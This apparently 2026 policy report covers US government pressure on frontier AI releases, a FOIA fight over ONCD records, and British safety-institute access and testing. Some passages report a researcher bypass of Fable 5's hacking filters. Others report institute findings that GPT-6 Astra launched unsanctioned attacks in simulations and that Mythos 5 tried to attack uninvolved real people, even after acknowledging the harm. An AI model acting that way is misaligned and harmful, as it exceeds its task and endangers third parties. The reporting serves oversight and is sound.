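A developer's customer list is a typical example of confidential business information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that Exemption 4 can apply when the owner customarily keeps the information private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The labs may well meet this test. Publishing the names could help competitors approach the labs' customers and help hackers work out which organisations hold a powerful model that the public can't yet use.

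But the government itself decided to clear particular organisations for early access. Exemption 4 requires that information be "obtained from a person", and Protect Democracy can argue that this decision wasn't. The government can answer that revealing the decision would reveal the customers. Both arguments have some force, and a partial release would respect both. ONCD could black out the partners' names but release the dates, the number of partners and any criteria in the messages. It could also name labs that have already disclosed their participation. ONCD maintains that it can't reasonably separate anything for release, including from 46 pages of correspondence.

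The labs could weaken the Exemption 4 claim, since it exists to protect their interests. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, had withheld documents under Exemption 4 in *Energy and Policy Institute v. TVA*, a 2026 appeals court ruling. The law firm McGuireWoods dropped its objection to releasing some of them while the Vaughn index was still being prepared, and the authority released those documents. If an AI lab told ONCD it did not mind disclosure, the claim would be much harder to defend for that lab's messages, although Exemptions 1 and 3 would remain.

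### What a court can do

The rules formally favour the requester. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, a judge reviews afresh the agency's decision to withhold records, reads the exemptions narrowly and puts the burden of justification on the agency. But judges often rely on written declarations from officials. *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. United States Customs and Border Protection* explains that courts presume these declarations are made in good faith, and can decide a case on them alone if nothing in the record contradicts them and there is no evidence of bad faith. Judges are especially reluctant to second-guess officials' predictions of harm to national security.

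Protect Democracy could therefore use the official's remark in August and the meetings with companies to contradict a declaration, even if neither proves that the framework is unclassified. A judge who has doubts can ask for a better explanation or read the documents privately. In *Center for Public Integrity v. U.S. Department of Defense et al* (2020), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia asked to see some Exemption 5 material because the agencies' index and declarations were too poor to base a decision on. A judge could read seven pages quickly, but Protect Democracy's lawyers would not see them and could not point out what the judge had missed.

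In the same 2020 case, the requester won a preliminary injunction and then complained that the agencies were still withholding too much. The judge replied that the injunction covered only non-exempt information and that the parties would have to litigate the exemptions separately. Protect Democracy's motion also asked for speed, so even if the court had granted it in full, the government could have met the September 30 deadline with an index and no documents.

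A ruling on the exemptions may come too late to be much use. The 28 messages span 12 weeks, and developers release new models every few weeks or months. A judgment in 2027 could help outsiders check for favouritism by revealing which organisations had early access in the summer of 2026, but it would not help a company that wanted to apply for access at the time. The government could also appeal, or replace the framework with a new version that Protect Democracy would have to request separately.

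The lawsuit also can't produce every relevant record. ONCD is subject to FOIA, but the White House Office, where the president's closest aides work, is not. The companies are private, so FOIA doesn't apply to their copies of the framework or their emails. The NSA, whose director decides which models are covered, is not a defendant. The narrowed request doesn't cover test results or any changes developers made because of them, so even a complete victory wouldn't give outsiders the government's findings on any model.

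## The June 2026 release restrictions: voluntary or compelled

The earliest of the 28 trusted-partner messages that the government withheld in the FOIA case dates from June 25, 2026. The next day, the Commerce Department let selected organisations resume using Anthropic's Mythos 5, which it had forced offline two weeks earlier. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 that same day, but only to customers the government had cleared. OpenAI had agreed to a government request, whereas Anthropic was under an order. However, OpenAI agreed while its main rival's best models were unavailable, so it may not have felt free to refuse.

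### The order to Anthropic

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went only to partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 went to the general public, with filters to block hacking requests. Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of the filters. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on June 11 during a White House call about something else, and then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

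At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, 2026). US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. The company could not check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had cut off all users.

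That night the company published a *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. It wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said the bypass amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the administration's version on X. He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly issued the order after he refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

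Both sides agree that they talked before the letter arrived, but accounts differ on when Anthropic's 90 minutes to act began. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at the company who said officials called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes. The Decoder reports that the 90 minutes began after the letter arrived. In the first account, the government waited until almost three hours after its own deadline to act, while in the second, Anthropic complied about three hours late.

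Anthropic and the administration also disagree about the launch. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved Fable's release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Two days earlier, a source close to the company had made a weaker claim, that Anthropic had notified officials several times and they had not objected. Administration officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" Executive Order 14409, although the order describes its review process as voluntary.

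### The terms of the return

Lutnick's second letter, on June 26, dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex. He could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models.

Anthropic gave its fullest account that day in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had tested weaker models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and several found the same ones. Anthropic also disclosed that Fable had written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, a fact missing from the June 12 statement. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code, so the omission may not matter much technically. But anyone relying on the June 12 statement would have thought Fable had only found flaws.

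To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published its own report, so the public knows of this finding only through Anthropic. If Anthropic relayed it accurately, the finding is awkward for the administration because it covers the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent his first letter. Those safeguards could still have had one hole that worried officials.

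The two sides also described their deal differently. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) cites a copy of the letter seen by Reuters and reports that Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He could reimpose the controls if the company failed to meet its commitments.

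Anthropic instead listed four commitments: earlier government access to its models and their safeguards, quick reporting of serious bypasses, staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a common industry standard. It presented them as partly existing work and partly new proposals, and did not mention that the controls could return. Someone who read only the post would think Anthropic had offered the commitments voluntarily, but the letter makes at least some of them look like conditions.

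### The request to OpenAI

ONCD and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had made such a request before a release. OpenAI confirmed the request on June 26 in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) and said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. OpenAI judged that the model had not crossed its "Cyber Critical" threshold. In tests on two web browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete, working attack.

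OpenAI described the government's role in three ways. Its announcement said that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI only notified it. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI as saying that it submitted names and the government gave feedback. According to Quartz (2026), chief executive Sam Altman wrote in a memo to staff that the government was approving access customer by customer, starting with 20 partners. The memo, which implies that officials had a veto, is probably the most reliable of the three accounts because Altman wrote it for people who had to carry out the arrangement.

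### Why these cases became public

Anthropic could not have kept the June 12 order quiet, because it had to withdraw a product that was already in wide use. One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on June 23 (The Next Web, 2026). Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it, and some European lawmakers called American power over the models a "kill switch". These were comments by individual politicians rather than formal government protests, but they kept the dispute in the news. Reporters obtained copies of all three letters.

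Anthropic and the government had already dealt with each other much more quietly. Some weeks before the order, Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that would get access to Mythos, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company cut off a global telecommunications firm soon after the government asked. The only partner to lose access had little reason to announce that the government distrusted it, and the public learned of these dealings from coverage of the June dispute.

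GPT-5.6 falls between these cases. No customer lost anything they already had, but OpenAI was launching a flagship model that almost nobody could use, and The Information had reported the plan the day before. If OpenAI had postponed the launch without giving a reason, outsiders could not have told whether the delay was for ordinary testing. Other developers may have received requests of that kind, and outsiders can't tell from the two June cases how often this happens.

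### What stayed hidden

The main technical evidence is Amazon's report, which Anthropic showed to Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security. She judged that the researchers had asked only what normal defenders would ask, and that the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings. Moussouris does not work for Anthropic, but the company chose her, and people who might disagree with her have not had the same access.

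An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic answers that the bypass exposed no Mythos-level ability. Both statements could be true. If they are, the case for the order depends on whether officials reasonably feared that the same bypass could unlock more than it did. The report and the government's analysis would help outsiders judge whether that fear was reasonable.

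Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, said at a House hearing in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He named CAISI as the part of the department that does such assessments (S&P Global (2026)). He did not say when it had assessed Fable. Semafor reported that some in government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, but it could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said the White House never raised the suspicion with the company.

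The criteria for choosing partners are just as unclear. Anthropic described those approved on June 26 as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, a category that would fit thousands of companies. A hospital left off the annex could not tell whether officials had rejected it or Anthropic had never proposed it.

Little is known about the negotiations either, and no one has published a record of what each side asked for. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* described intense daily talks. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown had met Lutnick, and that officials promised to lift the restrictions once the company had addressed their concerns (Fortune (2026)).

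Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House tried to fill some of these gaps with a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked Lutnick whether other models had the same capability, whether he had first sought a voluntary pause, and what criteria he would use to restore access. They offered to hear the answers in a classified session if necessary. Kessler later answered one of their questions publicly, saying that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that, in his view, they did not need to.

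### Whether a company could refuse

Cooperation is voluntary, in the ordinary sense, if a company that declines loses only the benefits of cooperating. By this standard, Anthropic's withdrawal of its models was not voluntary, because Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. OpenAI's case is harder to classify, because no public evidence shows that anyone threatened it.

According to the administration, coercion was a last resort against a particular danger. Officials asked first, and they lifted the controls within three weeks, after Anthropic had changed its safeguards. They took no action against OpenAI. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had taken the warning seriously. This account fits the sequence of events reasonably well, but it also implies that a company can avoid an order by doing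 what officials ask.

Critics conclude that the United States now has a de facto licensing system. "Companies will not screw with the White House," one person told Axios. Dean Ball, who used to advise the administration on AI, calls it an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. An official told Axios that any model at Mythos' level or above would have to go through the administration before release, which is hard to reconcile with a voluntary process. Kessler's testimony is better evidence because he gave it publicly and under his own name. When asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, he said that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers who bypass the process in the June order, and that companies now know this.

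Those tools can influence a developer even when no official mentions them. Suppose a forced withdrawal would cost a developer ten times as much as a limited preview, and agreeing to the preview removes the risk of a withdrawal. The developer then expects to save money by agreeing if it thinks a refusal has more than a 10% chance of leading to a withdrawal. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI had reason to take the risk seriously because it had just seen its main rival go through a forced withdrawal.

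Companies might also agree for their own reasons. Anthropic had restricted the first Mythos model in April, before any order, and in its June 12 statement it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. Amodei wants a federal agency with that power, while Altman prefers an international forum that certifies companies and countries, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI gave the limits of its own testing as one reason for a phased release, and Altman told staff that a limited preview was the best path to a wide release as soon as possible (The Information). Anthropic had also recently filed for a stock market listing, and a long fight with the government could have made it harder to sell shares.

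These motives explain why both companies were willing to compromise, but not the form the compromise took. OpenAI attributed the limited preview to the government's request and openly disliked it. Without the request, OpenAI would most likely have released GPT-5.6 more widely, and it probably judged a short delay safer than a dispute.

A company that thought an order unlawful could go to court, and the June 12 order looks open to challenge. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In three advisory opinions since 2009, it had also concluded that using software remotely is not an export. But Anthropic would have had to stay offline or break the order while a judge considered these arguments.

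### The Pentagon precedent

Anthropic had already seen that refusing a government demand could bring penalties. In its dispute with the Defense Department over military use of Claude, it would not drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated with Amodei by email for three months. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, which treats a company as a danger to national security. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which treats a company as essential, to compel it to supply the model without restrictions.

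Hegseth carried out the first threat. On August 27, a federal judge ruled that the government's sanctions were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026)). The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. By the end of the case, the government's only complaint specific to Anthropic was a lack of "trust", which it blamed partly on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

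The ruling does not cover the June export controls, which came from another department under another law, and a White House official told Axios that the two disputes were unrelated. A narrower case about the supply chain label was still pending in an appeals court in Washington in late August (Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026)). But the ruling establishes that this administration punished an AI developer for criticising it, so other developers' fear of punishment is reasonable. The ruling came six months after the sanctions, although the judge had temporarily blocked them earlier, while Fable 5 was offline for less than three weeks. Even a company with a good legal case could therefore expect to get its product back sooner by making a deal than by suing.

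The lawsuit is also the only reason outsiders have seen Michael's memo and the emails. Comparable records from June would be the best evidence of what happened then. If CAISI assessed the bypass before 5:21 p.m. on June 12, and compared Fable with other models, Kessler's account would be much more credible. If the assessment came after that, officials acted first and found their reasons later, as they had with Michael's memo.

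OpenAI's launch plan from before the government's request would help show whether the company restricted the release voluntarily. A small preview already in the plan would support the view that the company had its own reasons for the restriction, while a date for general release would show that the request changed the company's plans. Messages mentioning export controls would suggest government pressure. The number of proposed customers whom officials rejected would help measure how far the process resembled licensing.

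The clearest evidence that requests are voluntary would be a developer that declined one, released a comparably capable model and suffered no penalty. As long as every developer agrees, outsiders cannot tell from that alone whether a developer acted out of fear, conviction or convenience.

### The Joint Commitment

On September 29, after a White House meeting, President Trump signed a two-page accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, with OpenAI's president and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The White House published deadlines for the accord in December. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding".

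Each company promises to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the work. By the end of January 2027, outsiders should be able to ask each company who its auditor is and who sits on the committee. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company are publicly traded and normally disclose their board committees anyway. If a company can't name an auditor, that will be good evidence that it has not kept its promise.

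It is much harder to check whether the controls are effective. The auditor is to assess whether they are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), but the company decides what is intended. A filter designed to stop half of all dangerous requests would pass if it stopped half. Auditors report to the board committee, and none of the four promises requires a company to publish the auditors' findings.

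A public promise may still have legal force. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that breaks its promise. Such action would probably work against a company that falsely claimed to have an auditor, but a claim of "robust internal controls" would be hard to disprove because the phrase is so vague. An investigation could also let officials demand internal documents that the public would never get by asking.

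The accord does not settle the questions raised by the June restrictions. Cato, which otherwise likes the accord's approach, objects that it leaves unclear when, how and on what grounds the government can intervene. The accord includes no commitment from the companies to disclose government requests to limit a release, or from the government on how it would treat a company that refused one.

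## Britain as a second source: a withheld model and a confirmed discovery

Almost everything outsiders know about the June restrictions came from the US government, the two companies or people close to them. Britain is an obvious place to look for a second source, because UK AISI tests many of the same models as CAISI and publishes more about them. But most of those models belong to American companies, which can stop supplying them, either by their own choice or at the US government's request. In September 2026, Anthropic released a model that UK AISI had not tested. In December, British officials confirmed a discovery that two American companies had first reported to the US government.

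### Voluntary access

UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that an MP asked in July 2025 whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark answered that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use. A year later, MLex summarised a report that praised the institute's technical ability but found it still relied on companies' voluntary cooperation.

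That cooperation started slowly. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers backed the idea of governments testing their models before release, but the summit produced a chair's statement and no contract. In April 2024, Politico reported, citing four people close to the matter, that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without having let the institute test them first. Anthropic had also launched models that March without giving the institute pre-release access. Its co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that the company was working with the institute on how to run such tests, and called them "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

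By that November, the British and American institutes had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, according to the AI Security Institute. Google DeepMind later gave early access to Gemini 3. In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that the British institute had been given Mythos and Fable ahead of their launch, as very few other bodies had (transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). One reason for the change is probably that developers benefit from the tests. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes specialists who find weaknesses in a company's safeguards and help strengthen them.

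Britain has also published more of the paperwork than the United States has. Its memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are on the government's website, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, the company promises the institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models. Outsiders can hold the company to that promise, but it doesn't specify how early the institute gets access or whether the models' safeguards will be off.

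### What the institute publishes and withholds

In April 2026, the institute published its tests of an early version of Mythos. The model was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, some people had dismissed Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos as a publicity stunt. The institute's tests gave them a result from outside the company. The British government cited the tests in its *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), which warned business leaders about AI-powered attacks.

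The institute has also published findings unfavourable to the developers that give it models to test. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute tested whether the model would attack targets outside its assigned task. It simulated every action and switched off the filters designed to block such attacks. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an incident from the institute's own laboratory. During a test in July, Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated repeats, it often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The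 report was awkward for both the institute and Anthropic. CAISI, by contrast, has not published a report devoted to an American model since December 2024.

But the institute does not publish a list of the models it receives. In January 2026, an MP or peer asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given it the same early access that Google had. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on such matters because of commercial and security sensitivities, and that the institute aims to publish results where possible (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

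Officials have not kept to this rule. In June, when Washington's restrictions had made British access a political question, they volunteered that the institute had tested Mythos and Fable. They named Astra in September for much the same reason. If officials are more willing to mention access when it reflects well on them, their silence is stronger evidence that the institute lacks access at times when mentioning it would have helped them.

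British information law is of limited use to outsiders. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to UK AISI's records because UK AISI belongs to a government department. It does not apply to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, or to its cybersecurity arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NSA, however, must respond to requests under the American equivalent, though it can refuse them.

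Section 23 of the British Act extends this protection to information that GCHQ has supplied to other public bodies or that relates to GCHQ. The exemption is absolute, so officials do not have to consider whether the public interest favours disclosure. If UK AISI designed a test around a threat assessment from the NCSC, for instance, that part of its file would be exempt.

Officials have to do more to justify withholding other material. Section 24 covers information that they need to keep secret for national security, and section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would harm someone's commercial interests. Under both, officials must release the information unless the public interest in keeping it secret outweighs the public interest in releasing it. Exemption 4 of the American law, which the White House used for the names of trusted partners, has no such balancing test.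 A British requester could argue that the public needs to know which models the government has tested, and an official would have to weigh that argument.

The UK government can refuse a request because of its cost before considering these questions. It did so when one person asked for all current and former agreements with 14 named companies, including two Anthropic entities. The limit for a central department is £600, which the rules treat as 24 hours of staff time. The refusal is not evidence that the agreements contain anything sensitive, and a request for only the Anthropic agreements might have stayed under the limit.

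Parliament has had mixed success. On September 7, 2026, the chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that the institute had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months, then proposed a date when MPs would be away (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). But the best evidence about the model de Zoete's staff had not received came from a letter he sent to a parliamentary committee that same month.

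### The missing model

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 to approved partners in Project Glasswing. The following week, the Financial Times reported that UK AISI did not get the model before launch, although comparable American organisations did. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute in this way.

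De Zoete confirmed in his letter that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. This is strong evidence because de Zoete was writing to Parliament under his own name and had reason to wish it were untrue.

He also defended the institute's position, writing that it could still test models that "represent industry-wide capability jumps" and had tested Astra before its release (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*). That would be a good answer if Mythos 5.1 could do little that Astra could not, but the institute would need to test Mythos 5.1 to find out.

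A Cabinet Office spokesperson avoided criticising Anthropic, telling IT Pro that the institute continued to work closely with the company (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent". He argued that UK AISI has more capacity than CAISI, so losing its tests would reduce scrutiny worldwide even if the American tests continued.

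### Why Anthropic withheld it

Anthropic has given no public reason for withholding the model from Britain. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked it to but could not confirm this, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a retelling of the Financial Times report by the Azerbaijani news site Minval Politika.

On September 24, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had made such a request, asking OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

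The request is therefore well supported, since officials on both sides of it agree, but the evidence connecting it to Mythos 5.1 is weaker. Kelly linked the request to three models the companies had launched on September 22, and no named official has said that a similar request covered Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier. The American official's word "every" would include Mythos 5.1, but it would also include Astra, which the institute tested at about the time it missed Mythos 5.1.

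Both facts are consistent with the US government insisting only on reviewing models before Britain did. OpenAI had submitted Astra for American review and could have passed it to Britain afterwards. Anthropic may have launched Mythos 5.1 before US officials cleared it for foreign partners. At launch, the company said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad, according to Minval Politika. This suggests that American officials had some say over who got the model, but not that they objected to UK AISI in particular.

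Anthropic could also have withheld the model without being asked. After the June export order, and with a share sale approaching, a cautious company might keep a new model in the United States until US officials approved its export. Outsiders could not distinguish this from compliance with a request, because the institute would lack the model either way.

Lack of time is a poor explanation for withholding the model if comparable American organisations received it. A security concern is more plausible. IT Pro describes Mythos 5.1 as having relaxed safeguards, and the previous Mythos had tried to attack real people during one of the institute's tests two months earlier. Anthropic or the US government might have wanted proof that the institute could contain the model better. But neither has given that reason. Anthropic also had similar incidents in its own tests, and OpenAI was willing to let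 the institute run Astra with its filters off.

In the same week, Anthropic gave the European Union's cybersecurity agency the older Mythos 5 after months of talks, but not Mythos 5.1. A general rule about foreign organisations explains both the British and EU cases better than Britain's regulation of online speech, which the lawyer Preston Byrne blamed. Some kind of American influence is therefore the most likely explanation, though it remains unconfirmed whether officials requested the restriction, imposed it as a condition, or left the company to guess what they wanted.

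### Whether access returned

On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request (Reuters, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. The next day, Narayan announced that Britain had worked with the United States to keep early access (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

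The minister named only one model that the institute was testing, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, so naming a Google model did not establish that anything had changed. Narayan would also have wanted to name an Anthropic model that day if he could. His silence is slight evidence that the institute did not yet have a new one, although Anthropic might have asked him not to mention it.

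Better evidence about OpenAI came on December 1, when the institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), based on tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. The newer model broke into a simulated company network in which the designers had planted no way in. It took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, on a test that staff had expected to use for months, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI confirmed that the institute had tested a pre-release version.

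| Model | Did UK AISI have it before release? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (June 2026) | Yes | A minister in the House of Lords |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | No | De Zoete's letter to a committee |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Yes | The institute and the Cabinet Office |
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (September) | Unclear | Reports of the US request to withhold them |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | Unclear | Narayan confirmed testing, but not when it began |
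| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Yes | OpenAI |

No public source appears to establish that the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. The October investigation of Anthropic's technology concerned the older Mythos 5. Narayan told Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### The cryptography discovery

British officials commented on the cryptography discovery on December 3, a day after American agencies disclosed it and two days before Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed their part.

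In a written statement, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, cited "yesterday's advisory from our US counterparts" and urged organisations to keep to Britain's existing deadlines for replacing vulnerable cryptography (National Cyber Security Centre's *NCSC advises urgent action on migration to post-quantum cryptography*). A reader of that statement alone could not tell whether the NCSC knew anything beyond what the NSA had published.

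Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told reporters that there had been a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms now in use, but gave no specifics, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. This was the first confirmation from outside the United States, and it came before the companies' own statement, so Whitehouse can't simply have been repeating it.

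How much Whitehouse's confirmation adds depends on what the NCSC had seen. The news site The Record reported that the United States had briefed the agency. If the briefing included the full mathematical argument, the agency's cryptographers could have checked it on paper or with ordinary computers, without the AI model that found the flaw. If the NCSC received only a summary, "valid" may mean little more than that it trusted the NSA. Whitehouse did not specify which it received, though a technical official would be taking a risk by vouching for mathematics that no one in the agency had checked.

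Outsiders can check published research much more easily than the December discovery, which only a small circle can examine. Anthropic had recently released four papers on attacks against newer encryption standards, which rely on mathematical structures called lattices and should withstand quantum computers. The NCSC and a group of outside cryptographers both judged that the papers posed no realistic threat. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, which developed the algorithms behind the standards, said that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall well short of what the attack needs (IT Pro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). The observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Lyubashevsky has an interest in defending IBM's work, but any cryptographer can read the papers and check his estimate.

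Together, the British and American statements establish that the weakness is real, that it was new, and that it affects cryptography in current use. Whitehouse's knowledge of it is good evidence that the information had reached the British government. The statements don't establish when it did, or whether the companies ever spoke to British officials directly. In the joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic mention reporting only to the US government, and say they have restricted access to the findings.

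The affected algorithms and the severity of their flaws remain secret. The Prime Minister's spokeswoman said the NCSC agreed with "the US assertion" that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Read strictly, those words do not rule out an immediate threat to a few targets, although she may not have chosen them so carefully.

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to replace their own vulnerable cryptography by mid-2027. Britain's timetable runs to 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest. Whitehouse called it "sufficient", though he said the NCSC would keep it under review. He also said 70% of British internet traffic was already protected. If the NCSC believed attackers were about to exploit the flaws, it would have had a strong reason to bring the dates forward. But a country's hospitals and power stations can't replace their cryptography as fast as two software companies can,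 and attackers might have inferred from a sudden new deadline how serious the discovery was.

British officials also added nothing about how the companies and Washington had worked together. They did not corroborate the NSA's reported request that the companies suspend their research. The NCSC could know that the mathematics is right without knowing whether anyone had made that request.

### When a second government is an independent check

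Britain is most independent when it can test a model without anyone's permission, either by downloading an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 or by buying access to a released one. It can then compare its results with American figures. But the British and American institutes' results are not always separate. They wrote their Kimi K3 report together, and the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* sets out a plan for them to share information across all their work, subject to national laws and contracts.

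British tests are harder to rely on for unreleased American models. Once Britain has such a model, its tests can be as independent as anyone's, and its reports on Astra and Mythos 5 suggest that fear of losing access has not silenced its researchers. But if the US government tests models first and chooses which ones to pass on, the British results can all be correct and still give a misleading picture of unreleased American models as a whole.

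Suppose four of 20 new models have a serious flaw, and American officials find three of the four and hold those models back. Britain tests the other 17 and finds the fourth flawed model. Its reports would put the rate of serious flaws at about 6%, when the true rate was 20%. To correct for this, outsiders would need to know which models Britain had not received, which ministers declined to say in January.

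Secret discoveries are different because Britain may have to rely on the first government for the evidence itself. As with the cryptography, Britain's confirmation is valuable only if its experts received enough information to find a mistake, rather than just the conclusion.

To serve as a second source, Britain must also be free to disagree with Washington in public, which is harder when it depends on American technology. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* says the country hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. According to MLex, the House of Commons science committee concluded that the American restrictions on AI models showed that even allies could cut Britain off from critical technology. A government in that position has reason to agree with Washington where it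 can and keep its doubts private. A British statement that contradicted the American account would therefore be stronger evidence than one that supported it.

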